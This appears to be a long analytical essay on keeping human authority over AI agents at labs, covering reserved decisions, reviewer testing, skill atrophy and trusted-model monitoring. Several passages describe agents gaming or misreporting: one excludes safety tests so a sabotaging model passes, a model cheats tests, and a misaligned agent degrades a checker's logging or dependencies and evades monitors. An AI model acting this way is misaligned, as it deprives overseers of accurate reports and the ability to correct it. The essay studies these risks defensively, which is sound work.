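Since staff can't judge everything well, a company could commit to leaving certain decisions to people, however capable its agents become. Senior staff at the leading labs already make the largest decisions, but only a commitment would stop a company from handing those decisions to agents once the agents seemed good enough. In a stock-market filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering mandatory "human review and approval of certain decisions". Pistillo and colleagues note that it has not said which ones.

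They suggest the list might include expensive training runs, the release of a model inside or outside the company, and any weakening of the oversight of agents. Existing lists of research decisions tend to leave out changes to oversight. Epoch AI's, for example, covers which experiment to run next but not whether to relax monitoring. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, published a perspective on automated AI research in October 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it treats an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight the agent needs. By that standard, the case for reserving a decision gets stronger as agents become more independent.

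A lab could carefully review a short list of decisions without using much staff time. If it reserved 50 decisions a year for staff and three people spent two days on each, the reviews would take 300 working days, a little more than one person works in a year.

A lab would have to define carefully which decisions need human approval. If people must approve any experiment that uses more than 1,000 chips, an agent could run ten experiments of 900 chips each and never ask. It might do this without trying to avoid the rule, because smaller jobs start sooner. Rules based on the total number of chips that an agent or group of agents uses would be harder to get around.

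Pistillo and colleagues also mention shutdowns of agents and training runs as decisions a lab might reserve for people. This seems unwise if it means only people may stop an agent, since automatic systems can react in seconds. The lab could instead let any person or monitor stop an agent or training run, and reserve for people the decision to restart it, which is usually less urgent.

The bigger difficulty is that decisions reserved for staff depend on many others that are not. Suppose a company will release a model only if it sabotages its task in fewer than 1% of safety tests. The model does so in 12 of 1,000 tests, or 1.2%, and fails. An agent preparing the results then argues that 300 of the tests were unrealistic. If those tests include six of the 12 cases of sabotage, excluding them lowers the rate to six in 700, or 0.86%, and the model passes.

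The executive would apply her rule honestly, but the agent's choice of method would already have settled the decision. The problem is hard to spot because excluding the tests might be right. The company could protect itself by having people choose the method before anybody sees the results, and by treating later changes to it as reserved decisions too.

For the many approvals that a company can't reserve, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, reviewer rotation and training in recognising fatigue. Staff have limited attention, so these measures work best if a lab applies them selectively. If every command required a pause, reviewers would probably just click through it.

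### Testing the people who decide

Pistillo and colleagues propose extending their seeded-flaw test to reserved decisions. A lab would plant bad proposals from agents among the real ones and count how often its decision-makers overrule the planted ones. A low rate would suggest rubber-stamping.

An executive who rejected every proposal would score highly because she would catch all the flawed ones, so the lab should also count how often she rejects sound ones. If she rejects 80% of the flawed proposals and 75% of the sound ones, she is hardly distinguishing between them. If she rejects 80% of the flawed proposals but only 5% of the sound ones, her approval is real evidence that a proposal is sound.

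Reserved decisions are also rare, so the test is imprecise. If a lab plants ten flawed proposals in a year and its executives reject all ten, the lab can be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 26% of such proposals.

The coin-toss design is a safer test for less important decisions. When two options are both acceptable, the lab could have agents favour one at random and measure how often staff choose it. Nobody needs to plant a flaw, and the lab can act on whichever option staff choose. But this measures how independent staff are, not whether they would catch a harmful proposal, so the lab would need planted flaws as well. It would also have to tell staff in general terms that it runs such tests, or it would be teaching its agents to manipulate colleagues who hadn't agreed to it.

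Decision-makers could also write down a provisional decision before they see the agent's recommendation. The analysts who had already stated a preference were somewhat less likely to end up agreeing with the agent, but they still gave way in most disagreements. A written record would at least let the lab see when people changed their minds and ask them why.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want to test directly whether people understand an AI system. A company normally supports a decision to release a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. People used to learn a lot by writing one, so a good safety case was evidence that somebody understood the system. Once AI can write a coherent safety case, a company can have one even if nobody there understands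 the system.

Under their proposal, the decision-maker would personally state that she understands enough to decide. Her statement would cover the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, she would have to show she can reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise it. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

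The analysts' experiment suggests that explanation is the weakest of these tests, because most of the analysts could explain their choices but often used the agent's arguments to do it. Predictions are harder to copy from an agent. Before a release, an assessor could describe several situations that the agents' report didn't cover, ask the executive how the model would behave in each, and then test the model. If her predictions are no better than guesses, she probably doesn't understand the system well enough to judge the report.

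Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write its product software. They were able to describe the necessary understanding and devise tests for it. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so it isn't clear whether the tests can distinguish a person who understands a system from one who has prepared well with an agent's help. An executive could have an agent draft her statement, including a plausible list of what she doesn't understand. The assessor would have to question her in person, without the agent.

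## Do staff lose the ability to run the systems themselves?

The code owner who can tell a good repair from a bad one probably learned by fixing broken exports herself. Agents now do much of that work. Without practice, her judgment may get worse, even though she keeps her job and her right to refuse. Colleagues who join after her may never develop that judgment.

People who study machines worried about skill atrophy, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, long before AI agents existed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how it happens in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

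### Left with the hard cases

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators keep the remaining tasks and gain two new ones, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over a process from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting with a few actions and it settles quickly, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Operators who have spent years watching a machine do the work may perform like beginners again. They also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

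An operator's understanding of the plant fades too. People easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

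Watching a system is also hard, though it looks easier than taking over from it. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but found that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

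A worse problem with watching is that it gives the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, but the company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operator does.

AI monitors don't get bored, so the half-hour limit matters less at a lab than in a control room. The rest of the argument applies rather well to labs.

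### When an agent-built scheduler fails

Suppose a lab's job scheduler used to have 400 faults a year, and a team of eight engineers fixed about 50 each. Last year agents rewrote the scheduler, and they have maintained it since. It still has 400 faults a year, but the agents fix 98% of them. The other eight go to the engineers, one each. One night the scheduler stops launching new jobs, the agents try for an hour to repair it and fail, and an alert wakes one of the engineers.

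She gets this fault because the agents couldn't fix it, so it is probably harder than most of the 50 she used to handle each year. It is also the first fault she has handled in about twelve months.

The engineer has to find out what state the system is in. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. She has been asleep, so she doesn't know which jobs are urgent tonight, what the agents changed last week or what they have tried in the past hour. The logs contain all of this, which is more than control room operators had in 1983, but reading an hour of work by several agents could take her much longer than an hour.

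It may not be obvious from the logs how the trouble began. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too large to control. For example, the scheduler may have been losing track of free chips for weeks while the agents restarted it each time it ran short. Every restart closed an alert, so nobody noticed that the restarts were becoming more frequent.

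Then she has to explain the fault. She knew the old scheduler well, which helps with ideas that all schedulers share, such as queues and priorities. But she has only approved the new code, never debugged it. She is less prepared than Bainbridge's operator, who once ran the plant he returns to, because she never learned the new scheduler and has half forgotten the old one.

When the engineer acts, she may make things worse. For example, she might clear the blocked queue, causing thousands of waiting jobs to start at once and overload the storage system. New alerts would then arrive, and she couldn't easily tell whether she had caused them or the original fault was spreading. An agent would offer an explanation if she asked, and she would probably accept it, because it's three in the morning and she has no theory of her own.

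She has some options that a plant operator lacked. She can reinstall last week's version of the scheduler, but it contains the same slow fault. She can also stop new jobs from starting and leave the diagnosis until morning. Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but halting a cluster is expensive.

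### What the studies measured

The evidence that AI erodes people's skills varies in quality, and much of what people cite as skill loss is something else.

On skill loss, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) mostly reports employees' worries. Alongside its August 2025 survey of how much work staff could delegate, the company interviewed 53 engineers and researchers. Some said they used to learn how a whole system worked by investigating hard bugs, because they read code and documents that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug, but Claude now takes them straight to the problem. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", since people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose them by relying on it.

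Other engineers weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if they were needed. Another said that AI had sped up their learning. Nobody tested these people's skills, their answers weren't anonymous, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The company's usage records show that staff were delegating more to Claude, though they don't measure how much practice staff were getting. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a coding session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

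In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI chat assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had learned.

The developers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper gives this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. It was widest on questions about debugging, the skill the engineer needs when the scheduler fails. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

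The trial found a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, because nobody in it had known Trio beforehand. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the problem may affect experienced staff too. Anthropic's summary of the trial describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of them had been coding for at least seven years.

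Evidence from outside controlled experiments is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use. Its tests rule out some other explanations, such as a difference in existing skill, but can't establish that AI caused the change. For evidence of causation, it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

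The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill they already had comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The figures cover 1,443 examinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

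Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

A larger Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors also showed no significant change.

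The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. An engineer whose agents fail one night is more like the Polish doctors, since she was relying on them until that evening.

The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a substantial loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. And AI didn't raise their detection rate while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

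Endoscopists who use AI still guide the instrument and watch the screen themselves, and the AI only marks what it finds. An engineer who hands a whole repair to an agent does none of the searching, diagnosis or repair work, so she probably loses more practice than they do.

None of these studies measured the skills of experienced engineers who run infrastructure. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, whose work is closer to that of infrastructure engineers, and 13 of them had at least seven years of programming experience. But the interviews covered how the developers supervise agents, not whether they could still work without them.

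The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they forget what they know. This should still worry a lab, because its infrastructure changes so quickly that an engineer who remembers everything but learns nothing new will soon be unable to run it. Staff also leave. If a fifth of the scheduler team leaves each year, about half of the people who once ran the scheduler by hand will be gone after three years.

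### Nobody reads machine code

A sceptic could accept all this and ask why it matters. Programmers once wrote processor instructions directly. Now they write in languages such as Python or C, software such as a compiler translates their code into machine instructions, and very few engineers ever read those instructions. Nobody says that compilers took away programmers' authority. Several engineers in Anthropic's interviews made this comparison, and one said that worrying about skills getting rusty assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was.

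The comparison between agents and compilers is right for some of the agents' work. It is weaker for the rest because an engineer who uses a compiler has already made the decisions. The rules of the programming language define what her program means, and the compiler has to preserve that meaning, so she can demonstrate the error if it doesn't.

A request to an agent leaves most decisions open. Suppose a manager asks for a scheduler that is fairer to small jobs. The agent has to decide what counts as small, how long a large job may wait, and whether a team can split one large job into fifty small ones. If safety evaluations are large jobs, they may have to wait until the weekend. Nobody chose that delay, and the manager can't call it an error because her request didn't rule it out.

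Compilers are also repeatable. The same compiler with the same settings should produce a program that behaves the same way, and because many companies use it, somebody else has usually already met any fault. An agent that receives the same request twice may write two different schedulers. The code it writes is repeatable once it exists, so a lab can store and test it, but then the code, not the English request, is the equivalent of the programmer's source file. Engineers have to keep and maintain that code rather than regenerate it as they would a compiler's output, so somebody needs to be able to read it.

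Finally, a compiler has no aims. Someone could hide a backdoor in one, but it wouldn't behave better when it detected a test. A misaligned agent might, and it could also choose a design that people would find hard to check. Staff who can't read the code would have to rely on tests, which are least reliable against such an agent. Even without misalignment, vague requests are a problem because they leave decisions for the agent to make.

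Compute kernels are much closer to a compiler's output. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the chip industry, reports that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote kernels for the company's own Jalapeño chip without help from kernel engineers, and that some ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human-written versions. OpenAI says it designed the chip to be a clear and predictable target for human and AI programmers.

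A kernel is tightly specified, since its output must match that of a slower version that people understand, to within rounding. If no engineer can explain why the faster version is fast, the lab loses some insight but little authority, because staff can compare the two versions on as many inputs as they like and go back to the slower one. This works only while the lab employs someone who could write the slower version for the next chip, and a lab that no longer needs engineers to write its fast kernels may not keep them.

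By the same reasoning, a lab could make a scheduler more like a kernel. Staff could write down exactly what it must guarantee, for example that no safety evaluation waits more than six hours, and have software check each guarantee continuously. They would then need to understand the guarantees but not every line of code. However, writing the guarantees takes effort and foresight, and they may not cover the problem the engineer faces at three in the morning, which is usually one that nobody foresaw.

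Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise what it does. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their evidence that the harm is already happening relies partly on developers' own accounts, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's interviews.

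### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that was impossible, she wanted them to practise on a simulator, as airline pilots do. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. Some of Anthropic's engineers already choose to do this.

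A lab can run such drills more easily than a chemical plant can. It can install a copy of the scheduler on a few spare machines, recreate a failure from last month and ask an engineer to fix it without an agent. The time she takes is a direct measure of whether staff can still run the system. None of the published studies provides such a measure. If all eight engineers spent half a day a month on drills, the total would be 48 working days a year.

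The lab would have to switch off the agents during a drill, because asking people not to use them may not work. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had explicit warnings, about 25% did. These were paid online participants, but a busy engineer has much the same temptation during a drill.

Drills also can't reproduce a failure that nobody has seen. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies and training people on rare faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. A few simple responses, such as freezing the queue or restoring an earlier version, are worth practising until they are automatic, because they give staff time to think.

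Real faults make better practice than recreated ones, and the scheduler team has plenty of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The lab could send one fault in ten, chosen at random, to an engineer instead of an agent. That would give the team about 40 more faults a year, or five each. If each took three hours longer than it would with an agent, this would add 120 hours of work a year, less than a third of the time the drills take. Urgent faults would have to be exempt, so the engineers would still get little practice under pressure.

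The lab could save money by giving all this practice to two specialists. They would keep their skills, but the lab would depend on them much as the French tobacco monopoly depended on its mechanics. Moving engineers between systems every few months lets more people learn each system, but none of them learns it well.

Both kinds of practice are hard to protect from budget cuts. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A manager who sees eight difficult faults a year is likely to conclude that the team needs less practice than it did when there were 400.

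Documentation takes less work, since agents can write it, but it is less useful than it seems. Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures can't cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps with their own understanding. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to provide intelligence. She also worried that operators who were used to computer displays might not have them in an emergency.

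A lab's manual should therefore be short, stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the cluster, and usable with plain logs instead of an agent's summaries. The lab can test the manual by asking an engineer from another team to restart the scheduler from it without an agent. An agent could pass the same test by drawing on what it already knows, so its success would be weak evidence that a person could pass.

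The lab could also require agents to write code that people can follow. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods the person understands, even when other methods would be more efficient. The loss of efficiency isn't always large. The scheduling rule that Google's agent found was both readable and efficient.

Staff might also learn from agents. In Anthropic's interviews, one senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that how much people learn depends on what they ask AI for. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of those developers by how they used it.

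| How the developers used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
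| Had it find and check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are very small, and because the developers chose their own approach, those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Still, the developers who asked questions after receiving the code took only about a quarter longer than those who just pasted it in. A lab could accept the extra time for changes to its scheduler or access system, but not for every change agents make.

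Good explanations may even hinder learning. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of the group without AI to the errors its members encountered and fixed themselves. An agent that taught well would sometimes have to withhold the answer and let the engineer search for it, which she won't want when she is short of time.

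An engineer who learns the scheduler only from the agents that built it will also learn their mistakes about it. She needs to check what they taught her against the scheduler itself, for instance by predicting what it will do if a rack of chips loses power and then cutting power to a rack on the test cluster.

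## Can weaker trusted models check the stronger ones on staff's behalf?

An engineer who learned the scheduler from the agents that built it can test what they taught her, but no team has time to do that for everything agents touch. A lab could give much of the checking to a trusted model, which is an AI model it has grounds to believe isn't working against it. The trusted model would read the work of the untrusted model that the agents run on, pass whatever looks sound, and send the doubtful parts to people. The trusted model is usually weaker than the untrusted one, which is usually the most capable model the lab has.

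If this works, staff need only good reasons to trust the weaker model and enough knowledge to settle the cases it sends them. They don't have to understand the strongest model or most of what it produces. In the overnight repair, the trusted model would read the whole transcript, which probably nobody else would read. It would look for signs that the agent had opened databases unrelated to the export or that the changed lines did more than the summary described, and it could do this without finding the best fix itself. The code owner would then start her morning review with a specific question as well as the agent's summary.

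### Why a weaker model might be enough

A lab can trust a model because of its long record, if staff and customers have used it for a lot of work and many people have looked for bad behaviour without finding it working against them. A lab can also trust a model because it lacks the ability to plot. To deceive the lab for long, a model would have to work out what staff can see, stick to a plan across many sessions and keep the plan out of any reasoning it writes down. A model that fails at much simpler planning probably can't do this, whatever its aims.

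Both grounds for trust have gaps. A track record covers only the situations a model has already faced, and labs replace their models so often that few build up a long one. A record can also count against a model. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks. A model that can't plot is unlikely to sabotage the work, but it can still make mistakes, and it may also be too weak to understand what it is checking.

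Optimists think weaker models can check stronger ones because checking often takes less ability than doing. An agent hiding something has to avoid every suspicious step, since the checker needs to notice only one. Some false alarms are acceptable because a person will review them. Weaker models are also cheaper to run, so a lab can have several copies read the same transcript, each to answer a different question.

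A lab could also keep the gap in ability small by moving in steps. Once the trusted model has thoroughly checked a slightly stronger one, the stronger one becomes the trusted model and checks its successor.

### How large can the gap be?

METR's *February 2026 progress report* shows that how well a monitor detects misbehaviour depends on how strong it is relative to the agent. Testers have also evaded monitors.

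Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly checking gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games in which one side tries to get away with something and a checker tries to stop it. The researchers measured the models' general ability by their Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo is a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

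| Game | What the checker has to do | Estimated success when the other side is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

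The debate figure is hardly better than the others, since a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The estimates fall further as the gap between the weaker and stronger models widens.

These success rates are too low for any lab to rely on, but they come from games much simpler than a lab's work. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a misaligned model might behave differently on its own. They also calculated the percentages from lines fitted to the results. In the actual code games, even the strongest models got a fault past the weakest checkers only about half the time. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their faulty programs ran properly; their faults were no harder to spot.

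The differences between the games may matter more than the percentages. Extra ability helped the checker more than its opponent in three games, but it helped the opponent more in the code game, which is the closest to what agents do at a lab.

A lab can narrow the gap in ability between the checker and the model it checks by using its second-best model as the checker. But the lab has less reason to trust that model than an older one, because it has a shorter track record and is more capable of plotting.

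### Mistakes in common

A checker also has to make different mistakes from the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

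Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and adds that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. Using a more capable checker may therefore make its blind spots more like the agent's.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too high and more accurate ones too low, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they would have got it wrong themselves.

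Suppose an agent answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker checker would answer 80 correctly and objects whenever its answer differs from the agent's. Suppose also that the checker gets the agent's five missed questions wrong too, giving the same wrong answer on three. It approves those three errors, so staff never hear about them. It objects to the other two and to 15 correct answers that it couldn't reach itself, so 15 of its 17 objections are mistaken. A real checker would do better, since it can often follow a correct argument that it couldn't have produced. But as the gap in ability between agent and checker widens, the answers flagged for staff will probably be mostly the agent's best work, which staff will find hardest to judge.

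Adding another checker helps less than it seems to if it misses many of the same faults as the first. When two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both, but this rises to 5% if the second misses half of what the first misses.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose checkers that fail differently. They used file compression to measure how many patterns two models' writing had in common, since similar texts compress better together. They then tested whether each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Across 38 models, after allowing for chance, the pairs with the least in common showed about half as much shared failure as those with the most.

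Even the least similar pairs of models failed together more often than chance would explain. The tests used questions with definite answers, not infrastructure work, but the result still suggests that a lab should measure how often its checker and its agents fail together instead of assuming that a different company's model will fail independently. The lab could measure this by testing the models on its own past faults.

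### A checker that has never seen the system

The checker also needs to know enough about the infrastructure to recognise when something is wrong. A trusted model with a long record is an older model, and its record comes from older systems. If agents rewrote the scheduler last year, the model's training data doesn't cover the new one. The agents have worked on the new scheduler every day since, while the checker sees one change at a time.

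If the renamed column in the overnight repair now holds chip-hours, a checker that reads only the agent's transcript will miss the problem, just as the agent's own tests would. To catch it, the checker would have to read the other team's change and have information about what researchers use the table for.

The lab can supply this background, as Meta did when it gave its kernel-writing agents a knowledge base. But if the agents being checked write the documents, the checker will learn about the scheduler from them, as the engineer did, and pick up their misunderstandings. It should be able to read the code, the running system, and the original requests from staff directly. That requires at least wide read access, and the checker will depend on each additional system it reads.

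### The systems that the checker depends on

A model that checks a lab's agents depends on the lab's infrastructure for everything it sees and does. The logging system delivers the transcripts, and the access system determines which files the checker may open to verify a claim. The scheduler allocates chips to the checker, which will fall behind if it gets too few. A repository holds the checker's instructions and the threshold at which it flags something. The release pipeline installs each new version of the checker, and another program sends its flags to a person. Agents already work in most of these layers and write the code in some of them.

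The checking can therefore fail even when the checking model is as capable as before. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the faults in the sessions it reads. An agent asked to save storage proposes keeping only the beginning and end of very long transcripts. The idea is reasonable, the summary describes it accurately, and the code owner approves it. If the missing parts contained the evidence for 40% of all faults, the checker now catches 54%. The number of flags falls, which looks like an improvement, and staff who test the checker on their collection of complete transcripts still find that it catches 90%.

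This can happen without a misaligned agent. People have already caused similar failures, such as the setting that kept flagged contractor conversations from Anthropic's reviewers. A misaligned agent would make matters worse because it could favour otherwise reasonable changes that weaken the checker, and each would look like ordinary maintenance.

The lab should also have the checker review changes to the logging system, but the checker would learn about the effects of those changes through that same system. Financial auditors have a similar problem, so they ask a company's bank to confirm the balance directly instead of relying on the company's records. A lab's checker likewise needs evidence that reaches it by a route the checked agents don't maintain.

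The machines that agents work on would send a copy of every action straight to a separate store, where nobody could edit or delete it. The checker would run on its own chips, get its permissions from its own small access system, and send its flags directly to staff. Agents could propose changes to this system but not install them, the same limit that would protect the lab's main access system. The checker needs more than the separation of duties that corporate administrators recommend, because an agent with no power over the checker itself may still maintain something the checker can't work without.

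Such dependencies are easy to overlook. A separate log store may still use the company's login service, its internal network and the program that syncs its machines' clocks. Staff could list these shared services, then disconnect the checker from each in turn to see whether it keeps working. Any service the checker can't run without belongs on the list of systems that agents may not change by themselves.

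Staff can also run some simple checks without understanding the agents' work. If the scheduler started 10 million sessions yesterday and the checker received 9,985,000 transcripts, somebody should find out what happened to the other 15,000. The comparison is useful only if agents can't alter both numbers, so at least one has to come from the separate system. Staff could run a small seeded-flaw test every day, with sessions that start where agents' sessions normally start. Handing the transcripts straight to the checker would test the model but not the path transcripts normally take to reach it.

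One drawback is that the separate system will break too. The lab's best agents could probably repair it fastest, but the system exists to check them. The trusted model could help, but even the strongest agents often fail at building infrastructure, and an older model would presumably do worse. Staff would have to do much of the work themselves, which is a good reason to keep the system small. The work would also give some engineers regular practice on an important system.

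The lab has to decide in advance what agents do when the checker fails. A checker that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If 30,000 agents kept running during those hours, they would do 1.3 million agent hours of unchecked work. If they paused instead, the lab would lose only 0.5% of their working time. That loss seems acceptable, at least for agents with access to important systems.

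Growth may threaten the separation more than breakdowns do. More agents produce more transcripts, so the checker needs more chips, and new chips need new drivers and network code. Shlegeris expects certain pressures to push agents into building the lab's main infrastructure, and the same pressures apply to the checker's infrastructure. If the checker falls a week behind on transcripts, letting an agent speed it up will look like a safety improvement.

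### Six generations of vouching

Increasing capability in small steps, with a check at each one, can work far better than one large jump. In Engels and colleagues' mathematical model, a checker that succeeds 99% of the time against an equally able opponent would succeed only 9% of the time against one 1,200 Elo points stronger. If the lab instead goes through six generations, each 200 points stronger than the last and checked by the one before it, each check succeeds 97% of the time and all six succeed 83% of the time.

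The advantage disappears if the task doesn't favour the checker. If checker and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, a direct check succeeds 0.1% of the time and the chain of six succeeds 0.02% of the time. These figures assume that general ability translates fully into skill at checking and at evading.

When each model generation checks the next, the whole chain is less reliable than any single check. If each check has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that six in a row are all correct is 0.95^6, or about 74%. A lab that releases a new model every few months could go through six generations in about two years.

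The multiplication assumes that the links fail independently, so one link's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. If all six links shared a blind spot and could only fail together, the chance that the chain holds would be 0.95. If no two links ever failed together, it would be 0.70. The calculation also assumes that checking gets no harder with each generation. If each link's chance of holding fell by 0.02 per generation, from 0.95 to 0.85, the chance that all six hold would be 0.53.

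People who favour gradual handover argue that mistakes needn't accumulate, because a later generation may notice and repair a fault it inherited. If each generation has an even chance of doing so, the probability that the sixth is sound rises from 0.74 to 0.91. This is a good argument about honest mistakes, but it is much weaker if the fault is misalignment, because a misaligned generation may not try to repair itself and would then do the next check.

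Human checks between generations help in proportion to how many wrong approvals staff catch. The table assumes that the lab fixes whatever staff catch before moving to the next generation.

| Share of wrong approvals that staff catch | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.955 | 0.76 |
| Half | 0.975 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

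Staff who are convinced by the old model's report on the new one may be close to the 10% row. To do better, they need evidence the old model didn't select, such as results from their own experiments or an outside assessor's. Two years of development would include only six of these reviews, so a lab could spend weeks on each.

### Should staff hand over the checking?

A bolder plan is to have AI models do all the checking, including the doubtful cases that staff would otherwise settle. Its supporters compare AI checkers not with a perfect checker but with the people they would replace, who make mistakes, leak secrets and grow tired of alarms. If a researcher approves 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, her approval already protects nobody, so removing it changes little.

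On this view, handing the job over to AI checkers makes a lab safer if they are more capable than staff at every part of it and at least as trustworthy. Staff could establish that the checkers are more capable by working alongside them for several months. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because it requires that the checkers behave on the job as they did in tests. Supporters suggest having models watch one another, so that several would have to fail at about the same time for harm to go unnoticed. But this protects the lab only if the models' faults are no more alike than people's, and the studies of shared errors give little reason to assume that.

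In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A manager's review may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss ones he is hiding. The review is still good enough if she has separate evidence that he isn't hiding any. Similarly, a weaker model might adequately check a stronger agent's work for honest mistakes, but a lab would need a much higher standard of checking to rely on it against deliberate sabotage.

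Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far AI help can extend people's ability to judge work. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI models divided it into small tasks and debated the difficult points. Lab staff might one day be in those workers' position. Carlsmith is more hopeful about work that experiments can test, and he suggests testing methods of checking work on problems whose answers people already know. A lab's infrastructure suits such tests well because its records contain hundreds of past faults with known causes.

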